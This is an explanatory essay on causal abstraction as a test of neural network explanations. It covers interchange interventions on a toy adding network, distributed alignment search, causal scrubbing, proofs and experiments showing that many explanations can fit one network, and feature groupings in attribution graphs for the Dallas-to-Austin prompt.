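Suppose an engineer makes an intervention i on the network. She can let the network finish its calculation and then translate the resulting state upward. Or she can translate the intervention upward and carry it out in the high-level model instead. H is a causal abstraction of L if both routes lead to the same state, for every intervention that ω translates:

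τ(state of L after i) = state of H after ω(i)

This condition covers the intermediate steps as well as the final answer, but not every possible intervention. For example, setting one neuron to a million corresponds to nothing in an explanation about numerals and units, so ω leaves it out.

The alignment map assigns a set of network parts to each high-level variable and specifies which states of those parts correspond to each of the variable's values. Each part belongs to at most one variable, and the map leaves out parts that belong to none. Geiger and colleagues prove that every such map combines three operations: dropping some parts, grouping others into larger variables, and treating several states of a group as one value. They illustrate the last operation with Yablo's pigeon, for which scarlet and crimson both count as red.

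A map can also merge variables that have different effects. Rischel and Weichwald (2021), in *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models*, discuss replacing two kinds of cholesterol, LDL and HDL, with a single variable for the total. Two diets might produce the same total with different amounts of each kind. If the kinds affect health differently, the total doesn't determine the effect on health, and the two routes can lead to different states. The simplification works better if the only diets considered have similar effects on LDL and HDL. Whether a high-level variable is acceptable therefore depends partly on which interventions people are considering.

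### A network that adds three numbers

A blog post from the Stanford AI Lab introduces the method with a network that adds three numbers. A smaller network for the same task shows why testing one neuron at a time can mislead.

The network receives x, y and z and has two hidden neurons, h1 = x + y + z and h2 = x + y − z. It outputs h1, so it always adds the three inputs correctly. The proposed explanation is that the network first computes S = x + y and then adds z.

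To test this, we run the network on a base input, (1, 2, 3), and a source input, (4, 5, 1). In the base run, h1 is 6 and h2 is 0. In the source run, h1 is 10 and h2 is 8. In the high-level model, S is 3 for the base and 9 for the source, so combining S from the source with z from the base gives 9 + 3 = 12. If some part of the network plays the role of S, copying its value from the source run into the base run should make the network output 12. Making this swap in both the network and the high-level model is called an interchange intervention. Neither input adds up to 12, so the network can't produce the right answer by repeating an earlier output.

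| Copied from the source run | h1 afterwards | h2 afterwards | Output | Output if this were S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 12 |
| h2 | 6 | 8 | 6 | 12 |
| Both neurons | 10 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
| Only (h1 + h2)/2 | 12 | 6 | 12 | 12 |

Copying h1 brings the source's z along with its x and y, and copying h2 has no effect because the output doesn't depend on it, so neither neuron is S. But (h1 + h2)/2 always equals x + y, and (h1 − h2)/2 always equals z. In the base run both quantities are 3, and in the source run they are 9 and 1. If we set the first quantity to 9 and keep the second at 3, the new h1 is 9 + 3 = 12 and the new h2 is 9 − 3 = 6. The network then outputs 12, as the explanation predicts.

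This works for every pair of inputs. If the source is (x′, y′, z′), the swap always makes h1 equal to x′ + y′ + z, which matches the high-level model's output. Interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of interchange interventions after which the network and the high-level model give the same output, and here it is 100%. If the inputs were random digits from 0 to 9, copying h1 would score 10%, because it gives the right result only when z is the same in both inputs. Copying h2 would score about 7%, because it gives the right result only when x + y is the same in both.

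If the base and the source are the same input, a swap changes nothing, and the score is the network's ordinary accuracy. That score would be 100% for any choice of neurons, so it can't show which explanation is right. The Stanford AI Lab notes that some trained models have perfect ordinary accuracy but imperfect interchange intervention accuracy. These models solve the task differently from the high-level model.

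The same reasoning can rule out a rival explanation, that the network first computes T = y + z and then adds x, which would give the same answers. For the inputs (1, 2, 3) and (2, 1, 3), h1 is 6 and h2 is 0 both times, but T is 5 for the first input and 4 for the second. Since the same neuron values occur with different values of T, no alignment map can recover T from these two neurons.

A sceptic might still object to the explanation that passed. The neuron h1 already holds the finished total and the output ignores h2, so the network doesn't seem to add z anywhere. The experimenter used h2 to work out how much of h1 came from x and y, but the network never does that calculation. Geiger and colleagues would reply that (h1, h2) and (S, z) are two coordinate systems for the same layer. Each can be calculated exactly from the other, and in the second system the output is S + z. In their view,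 experiments should decide which coordinates are useful, and individual neurons are not automatically the right units. I see no way to settle this by arithmetic alone, since both descriptions predict every swap correctly.

### Learning where to swap

In the adding network, anyone can find the right directions with a little algebra. A layer of a language model has thousands of neurons, and the Stanford AI Lab describes the number of possible alignments as astronomically large. Distributed alignment search, which Geiger and others introduced in 2023, finds directions by training. The engineer chooses a layer, a high-level variable and the number of dimensions the variable may occupy. The search then repeats these steps:

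1. Run the network on a base input and a source input, and describe the layer's activations along a new set of axes. A matrix specifies the axes. It turns them without stretching anything, so the change is exactly reversible.
2. Replace the base run's values on the chosen axes with the source run's, turn the axes back, and let the network finish.
3. Make the matching swap in the high-level model and compare the two outputs.
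4. Adjust the matrix to make the outputs agree better.

The search changes only the matrix, not the network's weights. In the adding network, it might begin with the axis for h1, which gives 10 instead of the correct 12. Turning that axis by 45 degrees, so that it points equally towards h1 and h2, gives 12.

One pair of inputs would not be enough to find the 45-degree direction. With the base and source used above, swapping along the direction 3h1 + h2 also gives 12. With a different source, (2, 2, 5), the high-level model predicts 4 + 3 = 7. Swapping along the 45-degree direction gives 7, but swapping along 3h1 + h2 gives 8.4. The search therefore needs many pairs, and a fair score has to come from pairs it didn't train on.

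Geiger and colleagues demonstrate the method on a puzzle about shapes. The input is two pairs of shapes, and the right answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. The obvious procedure is to check each pair and then compare the two results. For the base input "triangle, triangle; triangle, square", the answer is "false". In the source input "square, triangle; triangle, triangle", the first pair doesn't match. Copying that result into the base run makes both results "no match", so the answer should become "true".

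With three shapes there are only 81 inputs, which make 6,561 combinations of a base and one source and 531,441 of a base and two sources. A computer can check all of them. The researchers first tested a network whose weights they had set by hand to follow the procedure, and it passed on every combination. They then trained a network of the same design on the puzzle. Nothing in its weights showed how it worked, but distributed alignment search found axes along which the procedure was a causal abstraction of the network.

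Rotating the axes is enough only if the network stores its variables along straight directions. To avoid assuming this, Geiger and colleagues allow any reversible translation of the activations in their theory. Sparse autoencoders aren't quite reversible because they never reconstruct the activations perfectly, so a swap made through one also inserts some error. Researchers have also proved that almost any explanation passes the test if the translation is flexible enough.

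### Why reading or steering is not enough

A probe is easier to train than a set of axes, but it tests only whether information can be decoded from the network, not whether the network uses it. In the adding network, a probe could recover x + y − z perfectly from h2, although h2 never affects the output. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) compares this to working out a word from the ripples that its block letters make in a pond, even though the pond does nothing with the word.

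Steering can change the output by putting the network into states that no input would produce. Geiger and colleagues point out that an engineer could steer a model through a part whose activation is identical for every input. An interchange intervention on that part would never have any effect, because it would replace the activation with the same value. The part would be useful for controlling the model but wouldn't help explain how it normally tells one input from another. Interchange interventions are better evidence of how the network normally works because they copy values that the network itself produced.

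Even so, a swap can combine values that never occur together. If every heavy object a model has processed was also large, then copying "heavy" into a run about a small object puts the model in a state it has never been in. If the explanation's prediction fails in that state, the explanation might be wrong, or it might only not extend to such states.

### Swaps in language models

Researchers first used the method on language models before distributed alignment search existed. In 2020, according to the Stanford AI Lab, Geiger and others used an early version to study models that predict whether one sentence follows from another. They wanted to explain why the models worked on new combinations of negation and word meaning, as when "this isn't a poodle" follows from "this isn't a dog". In 2021, Li, Nye and Andreas used swaps to find representations of meaning in language models. At that stage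 researchers had to guess where to look, often using probes.

They also found they could train a network to pass the test. In interchange intervention training, the swapped runs become extra training examples, and the high-level model's outputs serve as the right answers. For the adding network, this would mean rewarding the output 12 after the swap above. The Stanford AI Lab reports that adding such an objective improved the training of small language models to imitate larger ones. This helps someone building a model, but it can't explain a model that already exists.

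Anthropic's swaps of intermediate concepts, such as "spider" for "ant", give an idea of how well a simple high-level explanation predicts a recent model's behaviour. At best, the swaps produced the expected answer 70% of the time. The researchers calculated the "ant" component from the model's vocabulary instead of copying it from a run about ants, so these were not strictly interchange interventions. But the score still measures how often the model did what the explanation predicted after a swap.

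A score of 70% is hard to interpret by itself. The explanation may be right about 70% of the questions and wrong about the rest, or it may be right about all of them while the direction for "ant" captures only part of what the model uses. A low score can therefore count against the explanation, the alignment map or both. In the adding network, the correct explanation scored about 7% when the engineer looked for S in h2.

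The score also depends on how one counts errors. Geiger and colleagues imagine a high-level model that can add only multiples of 10, so it rounds each number down before adding. For 17 + 25 it gives 10 + 20 = 30, whereas the true sum, 42, rounds down to 40. If all final digits are equally likely, this model is right 55% of the time, with an average error of 4.5 and a largest error of 10. The average might satisfy someone who wants a rough estimate, but the largest error matters more for a dose calculator. Geiger and colleagues accept that some uses may require an explanation with no errors over a certain range of inputs.

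### Swaps that should change nothing

An explanation also implies that some swaps will have no effect. The source (2, 1, 9) has the same S as the base (1, 2, 3), so copying S from it should leave the output at 6, and it does. Copying h1 from it would change the output to 12, which also shows that h1 isn't S.

Causal scrubbing, a method from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, uses only swaps of this kind. For each part of the network the explanation mentions, it replaces the part's value with the value from another input, chosen so that the corresponding high-level variable stays the same. It gives the parts the explanation ignores values from random inputs. If the explanation is right, the network should perform as well as before.

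The explanation of the mistake about lengths lacked this kind of check. Sasaki and colleagues changed the cues and saw the answers shift, which showed that the cues matter but not that they are all that matters. Comparing 115 cm with 6.2 m gives the model the same two cues as comparing 110 cm with 1.2 m, because the numerals differ by 108.8 in both and the units are the same. An engineer could copy the parts that carry the cues from the 115 cm run into the 110 cm run, and fill the rest of the layer from unrelated comparisons. If only the two cues mattered, the model would still wrongly choose 110 cm.

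An explanation can pass causal scrubbing and fail interchange intervention accuracy, or the reverse. On the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, Erik and co-authors compare the two tests and find examples of both.

Causal scrubbing uses the high-level model only to decide which swaps to make, and never runs it to predict a new output. Suppose someone claims that the adding network forms S, adds z and doubles the result. The claim is false, but doubling doesn't affect which inputs share values, so causal scrubbing would make the same swaps as before and the claim would pass. An interchange intervention would expose the error, because the high-level model would predict 24 and the network would output 12. Erik describes a more worrying case, in which an "explanation" has a variable for every part of the network and each variable stores everything it receives. This explanation treats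 every detail as important, so it permits no swaps and always passes.

Causal scrubbing also compares average results over many inputs. If swaps made the output too high by 1 on half the inputs and too low by 1 on the other half, the errors would cancel out in the average. Erik notes that this choice is independent of the rest of the method, so researchers could easily change it.

Causal scrubbing is stricter in another respect. Suppose one part of a network sends its value both to the output and to a second part, which also feeds the output. An ordinary swap gives the first part a single new value, which travels along both routes. Causal scrubbing can send a value from one input along one route and a value from another input along the other. This produces combinations that ordinary swaps can't, and an explanation might fail only on those. However, the number of separate routes can grow exponentially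 with the size of the explanation.

Both methods test only the network's final output, so they can miss invented steps in an explanation. If a network always gave the same output, for example, an explanation could describe any internal process and still pass. Perfect interchange intervention accuracy establishes a causal abstraction when the explanation has a single intermediate variable, as with S. When it has several, the outputs can all agree even though some intermediate values don't correspond to anything in the network.

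A test that swaps only one variable at a time can also miss errors in an explanation. Imagine a network that makes the same calculation five times and uses the majority result. Changing any one copy never changes the output, so an explanation that gives each copy a different function could still pass the test. Early versions of the interchange method had this weakness, and later ones allow several swaps together. The weakness matters in practice because parts of language models can compensate for each other.

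Erik prefers not to say which kind of strict test is better. Someone who plans to edit a model's activations has a good reason to test the effects of swaps all the way to the output. The choice is less clear for predicting behaviour on unfamiliar inputs, because nobody has shown which kind of strictness makes an explanation hold up there. A stricter test also tends to require a longer explanation, which defeats part of the purpose of having a high-level one.

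### Chains of explanations

An explanation may have more than two levels. A reader might start with a broad concept, ask how the model arrives at it, and get an explanation in finer steps, each corresponding to groups of features. Testing each level against the one just below it would be much easier than testing every level directly against the network.

If every step is exact, this is enough. Geiger and colleagues cite a proof by Rubenstein and others that an exact abstraction of an exact abstraction is itself exact. In the adding network, S and z give an exact explanation. A coarser explanation is that the total is even if S and z are both even or both odd, and odd otherwise. This follows exactly from the first explanation, so it must also be true of the network. In the swap above, replacing an S of 3 with an S of 9 keeps S odd, and the total goes from 6 to 12, which is still even, as expected.

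Explanations of language models are rarely exact, and their errors can add up. Suppose an explanation in terms of features agrees with the network on 90 of 100 interventions, and a conceptual explanation agrees with the feature explanation on 90 of the 100 corresponding interventions. The two sets of 10 failures may not overlap, so the conceptual explanation is guaranteed to agree with the network on only 80. It might do better, because the failures may overlap or cancel out, but finding out requires testing it directly against the network. With five such steps the guarantee falls to 50%, and with ten it falls to zero. To guarantee 90% over five steps, each step would need 98% agreement.

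Even the 80% figure assumes that both tests used matching interventions and weighted them in the same way. If one team tests features on ordinary prompts and another tests concepts on jailbreaks, their two 90% scores don't guarantee anything about the whole chain on either kind of prompt.

With some measures of error, two successive simplifications can produce a larger error than the sum of their separate errors. Rischel and Weichwald give the example of a room with two air conditioners. One simplification ignores the effect of the second air conditioner on the temperature, and a further one ignores the first as well. They set both machines to their highest setting and measured the errors with KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The two steps had errors of 0.22 and 0.39, which add up to 0.61, but the error of the final model compared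 with the original was 1.52. The original model gave a 39% chance that the temperature would be above the lowest point on the scale, and the final model gave 0.01%.

They also prove that the total error by this measure can be arbitrarily large while both steps look nearly perfect. Their own measure avoids this problem because the error of two steps together cannot exceed the sum of their separate errors. In the same example, the steps have errors of 0.2 and 0.22 by their measure, and the whole has an error of 0.37. Anyone who reports a score for each level of an explanation should therefore use a measure with this property or also test the top level against the network.

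Errors can also build up from one calculation to the next within a single level. Erik considers a simulation of a double pendulum, in which tiny differences soon become large. A high-level model that follows the same equations with less precise numbers would match the original almost perfectly at each step and still end up somewhere completely different. It would do terribly on a test that compares only the final outputs, but very well on one that checks each step separately. The step-by-step test seems more sensible for someone who wants to know how the simulation works, but someone who wants to predict the pendulum's position needs the test of final outputs.

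Checking each link separately has its own risks. *Quantifying Consistency and Information Loss for Causal Abstraction Learning*

A 2023 paper proves that, in causal models that involve chance, a high-level model can be exactly right about the effect of X on Y and of Y on Z, and still be wrong about the effect of X on Z. Anyone relying on a whole chain of causes therefore has to test the chain as a whole.

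Researchers also have not agreed on how closely each step of a high-level explanation should match the network. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (Lorenz and Tull, 2026) shows that one equation, which essentially requires both routes to lead to the same state, covers most of the definitions in use. The paper adds a stricter definition, in which every high-level mechanism must correspond to its own arrangement of low-level parts. This would suit a reader who wants to see what carries out a single step, such as the forming of S. Under the usual definitions, the explanation as a whole can respond correctly to interventions even if its individual steps have no such match. The paper leaves open how often real examples would meet the stricter definition.

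## When one network fits several high-level explanations

Several explanations of the same network can pass every interchange intervention. The adding network in the previous section had the neurons h1 = x + y + z (its output) and h2 = x + y − z. It fitted the explanation that it first computes S = x + y, but not the rival explanation that it first computes T = y + z. Suppose it also has a third neuron, h3 = x, which does not affect the output. T now equals h1 − h3, so an engineer can test for T.

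She runs the base input (1, 2, 3), which gives h1 = 6 and h3 = 1, and the source input (4, 5, 1), which gives h1 = 10 and h3 = 4. T is 5 in the base run and 6 in the source run. To swap in the source value of T, she sets h1 − h3 to 6 and keeps h3 at 1, so h1 becomes 7 and the network outputs 7. The explanation also predicts 7, since x is 1 and T is now 6. The swap works for every pair of inputs, and swapping S still works. Both explanations are therefore causal abstractions of the same network, although they disagree about which numbers it adds first. The second explanation fits because the network includes h3, a neuron with no effect on the output.

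### What a free choice of map allows

In this example the alignment map only had to subtract one neuron from another. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, ask what happens if the map can be as complicated as anyone likes. They prove that any algorithm for a task is then a causal abstraction of any network that performs the task, given these assumptions:

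- One could list the possible inputs, even if the list never ended. This holds for texts and digital images.
- No two inputs put a layer in the same state. Sutter and colleagues prove that this is almost certain for transformers, the usual design for language models, before training and ignoring rounding. In a small trained network of another design, they compared 1.28 million inputs and found no two with the same state.
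- Every possible output is reachable from every layer, in the sense that some state of the layer would produce it.
- The network is large enough to give each variable in the algorithm a neuron of its own, in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network gives the right answers.

The two-neuron adding network breaks the second assumption, which is why it could rule out T.

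The proof builds the map one layer at a time. Leaving out some technicalities, it goes like this:

1. Give every state that the layer reaches on a real input its own serial number, and translate the state into new coordinates that each contain that number in some form. Any one coordinate is then enough to identify the input. If we assign a coordinate to S, we can look up what S should be.
2. Consider a swap. It puts the source's number in the coordinate for S and leaves the base's number in the others. No real input produces this mixture, so nothing yet determines which state of the network it should stand for.
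3. Ask the high-level model what the output should be after the swap. Find a state of the layer that no input reaches and that makes the network give that output.
4. Declare that the mixture stands for that state.

There are always enough unused states, because activations can vary continuously while the inputs and swaps can be listed one by one. Every swap now gives the right output, whatever the algorithm was. But the map achieves this by looking up the algorithm's answer and choosing a state that produces it. Similarly, if a foreign visitor took an arithmetic test through an interpreter who worked out the answers himself, full marks would show only that the interpreter could do arithmetic.

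Franklin-Hall made a similar complaint about theories of explanation that let people choose their variables freely. Sutter and colleagues describe the map in their proof as a form of extreme overfitting. The proof doesn't show that anyone could find such a map by training, so they ran experiments to test this.

### Perfect scores from untrained networks

Their first task was the puzzle about two pairs of shapes, with short lists of numbers in place of the shapes. They trained a small network to solve it and then tried three kinds of alignment map. The first used the neurons unchanged, the second could rotate the axes, as distributed alignment search does, and the third was a reversible neural network.

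How well each layer fitted the explanation that the network checks each pair and compares the results depended on the choice of map. When the map was a rotation, the fit was much worse in the third layer than in the earlier ones, which might suggest that the two checks are easy to separate early on and get mixed together later. When the map was a neural network, the fit was almost perfect in every layer. The most complex maps also scored over 80% on an untrained network with random weights.

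One explanation, that the network merely copies the first list and works out everything else in a single step, stayed at about 50% with all three kinds of map. The theorem implies that a suitable map exists, so Sutter and colleagues looked for the reason for the low score. A map trained on only 1,000 examples scored over 99% on those examples, but with 1.28 million it couldn't get above 55% even on the examples it had trained on. The map was apparently too small to memorise so many cases.

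They then studied the Pythia models, a family of small language models whose developers saved copies throughout training. The models had to complete text such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with the right name, "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the second sentence begins with the first or the second of the two names. The algorithm then picks the other name.

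The models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned this task, and those with 31 million and 70 million did not. Yet the algorithm fitted all four perfectly before training, when none of them could do the task. After training, it fitted the two smallest models less well. In the largest model, which began to master the task around training step 3,000, an eight-layer map scored nearly 100% at every stage, including before training began.

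These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network gives the right answers. An untrained model's activations still preserve the sentence, and the map is trained to produce the right name after each swap. The map can therefore learn the task itself, using the model for little more than storing the words. The map was tested on sentences it hadn't trained on, so the scores don't reflect memorised sentences. But the scores were low when the test sentences contained only new names.

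### Every explanation of a very small network

The maps themselves could be the cause of this problem. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) used much simpler maps, which assign groups of neurons to variables without combining their values in complex ways. They chose networks so small that a computer could check nearly every possible explanation.

The network in their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, a function that takes two inputs and gives 1 if exactly one of them is 1. Several procedures compute XOR. One checks whether at least one input is 1 and whether both are, and answers 1 if only the first check succeeds. Another checks whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is, and answers 1 if either check succeeds. The two procedures always give the same answer, but when both inputs are 1,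 both checks succeed in the first procedure and both fail in the second. They are therefore different explanations of what happens inside the network.

Méloux and colleagues searched in two ways, first by taking candidate algorithms and looking for groups of neurons that could act as each intermediate variable. They tried only two of the 56 algorithms that a network of this depth could implement in their scheme, and found 159 ways of matching them to the network with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including at least one for each algorithm.

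They also worked in the other direction, starting with circuits. By deleting parts of the network, they found 85 circuits that could still compute XOR by themselves. They then looked for ways to read each neuron as a logical operation consistent with its activations, and found an average of 536 readings per circuit (45,543 in total), not counting those that merely swapped the labels 0 and 1.

As the researchers widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the search that began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 in the search that began with algorithms. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match between an algorithm and the neurons, and none had exactly one interpretation of its circuits.

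These explanations all answer the same question, because Méloux and colleagues kept the behaviour and the kind of simplification fixed. They counted two explanations as incompatible if the two described different algorithms or the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

That definition gives larger totals than many readers would count. An engineer who wants to disable one step needs to know where it is, but a user who only wants to know which procedure the network follows can treat the same procedure in two places as one explanation. The circuit test is also lenient, because a circuit that can compute XOR with the rest of the network removed may not be what computes it in the intact network. The 159 matches are harder to dismiss, because they passed the interchange test and include two different algorithms.

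It isn't clear how far the problem extends to large models. When Méloux and colleagues trained one network on several logical functions at once, the number of explanations fell as functions were added, up to about four. A language model has to do many things with its neurons, so it may have fewer rival explanations than an XOR network. But they also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone. Nobody can count the explanations of a leading model, and Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who thinks the problem disappears at that scale should show why.

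### The salmon in the scanner

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain where activity seemed to track the task. The analysis tested so many places that some were bound to match by chance, and it didn't correct for this.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that explanations of untrained networks are the same kind of mistake, and that researchers should treat every explanation as a statistical estimate. They would first state three things: which questions about the network the explanation should answer, which explanations they are prepared to consider, and how they measure a wrong answer. The quality of an explanation *e* is then its average error over the questions:

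L(*e*) = average of D(the network's answer, *e*'s answer)

Here D measures how far apart the two answers are. Interchange intervention accuracy is a special case in which the questions are swaps, the candidates are ways of aligning the high-level model with the network, and D is 1 if the outputs differ and 0 if they agree. The accuracy is then 1 − L. If several candidates share the lowest error, researchers should report all of them. The paper calls a task identifiable if only one candidate has the lowest error, ignoring differences that don't matter.

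An estimate also needs a margin of error, which researchers seldom report for interchange interventions. For example, Anthropic's best score for swaps such as "ant" for "spider" was 70% on 50 questions. If there was one swap per question, a standard 95% confidence interval would run from about 56% to 81%.

To guard against dead salmons, the paper recommends running the whole analysis again on networks with random weights. If k of B random networks score at least as well as the real one, the p-value is

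p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

A small p-value means that a random network would rarely do so well. If none of 20 random networks matches the trained network's score, p is 1/21, just under 0.05. If all 20 match it, p is 21/21 = 1, and the score is no evidence that the network has learned anything. The eight-layer map for the sentences about names would fail this test, because it scored nearly 100% both before and after training.

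The paper applies this check to probes. Probes on every layer of BERT, an older language model, beat guessing at telling positive film reviews from negative ones, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. When the probes had to identify parts of speech, only those on the middle layers beat the probes on the random copies. A word's part of speech is often easy to tell from the word alone, and random layers preserve that information. Comparing probes with guessing therefore doesn't separate what the network learned from information that was already in its input.

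The right baseline depends on the claim. In a third experiment, researchers used probes to recover the latitude and longitude of places from a Pythia model's activations. For the baseline, they randomised most of the model but kept its embeddings, the learned lists of numbers that represent input words. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in location. This fell to about 38% after the randomised layers, and the trained model's later layers did clearly better than that. Keeping the embeddings let the researchers test whether the later layers add any geographic information, whereas randomising them too would have tested whether the model learned any geography at all.

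Beating random networks is a low bar, as the paper notes. It can show that an explanation depends on something the network learned, but two rival explanations may both pass this test.

### Questions that separate rivals

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses a tiny system with a known answer to show how rival explanations arise and what can rule them out. The input X is 0 or 1. Two internal parts, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if either part is 1. The system has two routes from input to output, and either is sufficient alone.

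Suppose a researcher tests a circuit by setting everything outside it to 0. Circuits containing only A, only B, or both would all pass. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't settle the choice between A and B, because they are the same size and have identical roles.

The researcher can tell these circuits apart by setting each part to 1 while X is 0. Setting A to 1 makes the system output 1, but the circuit that contains only B leaves out A, so it wrongly predicts 0. Setting B to 1 eliminates the circuit that contains only A in the same way, which leaves only the circuit with both parts. These experiments are interchange interventions, or swaps, because they give each part the value it takes when X is 1. This result is a good reason to prefer swaps to deletions when testing a circuit.

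Adding questions can rule out explanations that were perfect on the old questions, but it can never make a failed explanation pass. Someone who narrows the set of questions until a favourite explanation passes may also make others pass. It is hard to know which experiments to add. The two routes are easy to see in this system, but in a large network a second route may operate only on certain inputs, and nobody knows in advance which intervention would reveal it.

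However, more swaps would not rule out either the explanation in terms of S or the one in terms of T for the adding network with three neurons, because each already passes every swap of its own variable. Choosing between them requires some reason to prefer one map to the other.

### Restricting the map

The obvious way to avoid the result of Sutter and colleagues is to allow only linear maps, such as rotations. Their experiments give this some support. In the largest Pythia model, the scores with a linear map stayed close to the model's performance during training and approached 100% only at the end, so the untrained model did not score as if it could do the task. Sutter and colleagues say that this inclines them towards linear maps but that they can't formally justify the preference. Even linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy, which suggests that they too can learn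 part of the task.

If only linear maps are allowed, a true explanation would fail whenever it involves a variable that a linear map can't isolate, and a network may store some variables that way. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that language models represent days of the week on a circle and numbers on a helix. An explanation of how a model compares lengths could easily involve such a variable. Allowing only linear maps doesn't guarantee a unique explanation either. The map for T in the adding network was linear, and the maps in the XOR experiments were even simpler.

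Researchers could also allow any map but penalise complex ones. The eight-layer map fitted the largest Pythia model at every stage of training, whereas maps with one or two layers fitted perfectly only later. The complexity needed for a good fit therefore fell as the model learned, and a researcher could report that complexity instead of a single score. But she would still have to decide how much of a gain in accuracy justifies an extra layer. Researchers never settled the same question about probes, which can also learn a task by themselves if they are powerful enough.

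One can also fix the map before seeing the results of any swaps. Anthropic's researchers did something close to this when they calculated the directions for "spider" and "ant" from the words the model was likely to output. They didn't adjust those directions to make the swaps succeed, so the answers are unlikely to have been built into them. But a map fixed in advance is more likely to be wrong, so a failed swap is weaker evidence against the explanation.

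Requiring a map to work on new inputs would have exposed the one for the sentences about names, but only if the researcher had thought to change the names. The map still worked on new sentences that used the old names. The requirement therefore helps only if the researcher changes the right part of the input. It can also be too strict, since a map may fail on new names because it was trained on only a few dozen, even if the model handles all names in the same way.

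Geiger, Harding and Icard would tie the choice of map to what the network represents. Harding's conditions for representation, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi adapted, suggest how this could exclude some maps. An untrained Pythia model carries information about who gave the mango to whom, but it doesn't use that information to answer, since it can't do the task. A map that relies on this information would therefore be ruled out, however well it scored. But this test depends on a theory of representation, and Chalmers points out that philosophers don't have a complete one.

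### One adequate summary

These restrictions make a high score harder to obtain by accident, but none of them guarantees that only one explanation will score highly. A high-level explanation that passes an interchange test is therefore one adequate summary of the network, for the inputs and kind of map that the researchers used. Passing doesn't show that the network follows this procedure rather than an untested one.

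Whether it matters that several explanations fit the same network depends on what the reader wants. Méloux and colleagues note that physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions. Someone who wants to predict or control a model could likewise accept rival explanations that agree on every case she will meet. But a reader who believes the network has one true algorithm needs evidence that singles it out before she can claim to have found it.

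Most readers don't have to settle that dispute, because in practice rival explanations often make different predictions about some input or intervention. Suppose one explanation is that a model compares lengths partly by the size of the bare numerals, and another is that it does so partly by the number of digits before the decimal point. Both explain why it ranks 110 cm as longer than 1.2 m. An engineer could ask the model to compare 20 cm with 10 m, and then 90 cm with 10 m. All the numerals have two digits, so the second explanation predicts an equally strong preference for 10 m both times. The first predicts a weaker preference when the other length is 90 cm.

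## Building high-level explanations from features and circuits

In distributed alignment search, researchers start with a high-level explanation and look for network states that fit it. They can also start by finding the features that are active on a prompt, then group those that have the same function and treat the groups as the variables of a coarser explanation. Their standard example is the unfinished sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Austin".

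### From Dallas to Austin

A person would probably answer in two steps, working out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalling the capital of Texas. The model might instead have memorised the answer from a similar sentence in its training data. Lindsey and colleagues made an attribution graph to find out how the model got its answer.

The most detailed version of the graph shows individual features at individual words. Some respond to Dallas, some to Texas and some to the word "capital", while others make particular outputs more likely. The researchers grouped these features into supernodes and drew arrows between them. The "Dallas" group strengthens the "Texas" group, and the "capital" group strengthens one called "say a capital". "Texas" and "say a capital" both strengthen "say Austin". An even coarser explanation is that the model works out the state and then names its capital.

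To test this, the researchers suppressed one group at a time. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but hardly affected "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing "capital" weakened "say a capital" but left "Texas" largely unchanged. When they suppressed "say a capital", the model completed the sentence with something that wasn't a capital. So the model handles the two halves of the question separately before combining them.

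Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Ameisen and colleagues point out that if the graph has an arrow from one feature to another, suppressing the first will nearly always weaken the second, because of how they carry out the intervention. Effects further along, especially on the answer, are more informative. The best evidence is therefore the swap described earlier, in which replacing the Texas features with California ones made the model answer "Sacramento". Lindsey and colleagues also swapped in places that weren't US states, and these sometimes needed stronger activations to change the answer. This suggests the intermediate variable is closer to "which US state" than to "which region".

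The two-step explanation is also incomplete. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the model uses a shortcut from Dallas to Austin alongside the two steps. Someone who knew only the two steps might wrongly expect the model to be unable to answer "Austin" without its Texas features.

### Grouping by hand

Ameisen and colleagues use the acronym "NDAG" to explain why they group features. Three features are active on the word "Digital", and each responds to it in different contexts or with different capitalization. Only the word's first letter matters for the acronym, and all three features strengthen the same later features. The differences between them are therefore irrelevant here, as the difference between scarlet and crimson was to the pigeon.

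The researchers have no single rule for deciding which features belong together. Depending on what they want to show, they group features that respond to similar texts, favour similar outputs or have similar connections. They generally want the features in a group to strengthen each other and to push later features in the same direction. A label only has to fit the prompt being studied. For example, their "Michael Jordan" group includes a feature that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to his name.

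The strength of an arrow between two groups is a weighted average of the total input each feature in the receiving group gets from the sending group. Features that get more of their input from outside their own group have more weight. Suppose the "say Austin" group contains two features. One gets 0.6 of its input from the "Texas" group and nothing from its own group. The other gets 0.2 from "Texas" and half its input from its own group. Their weights are 1 and 0.5, so the arrow's strength is (1 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2) / 1.5, or about 0.47. The arrow doesn't show that one feature depends on "Texas" three times as much as the other.

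*Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) cites an estimate that this work takes an experienced person about two hours per prompt. Before probe prompting existed, its developer spent several days annotating activations for the Dallas sentence by hand, according to *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, a post about the project.

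### Automating the work

Ameisen and colleagues tried some automatic methods, such as clustering features by their connections, but none could produce all the groupings they needed. Three newer methods use different evidence to group features.

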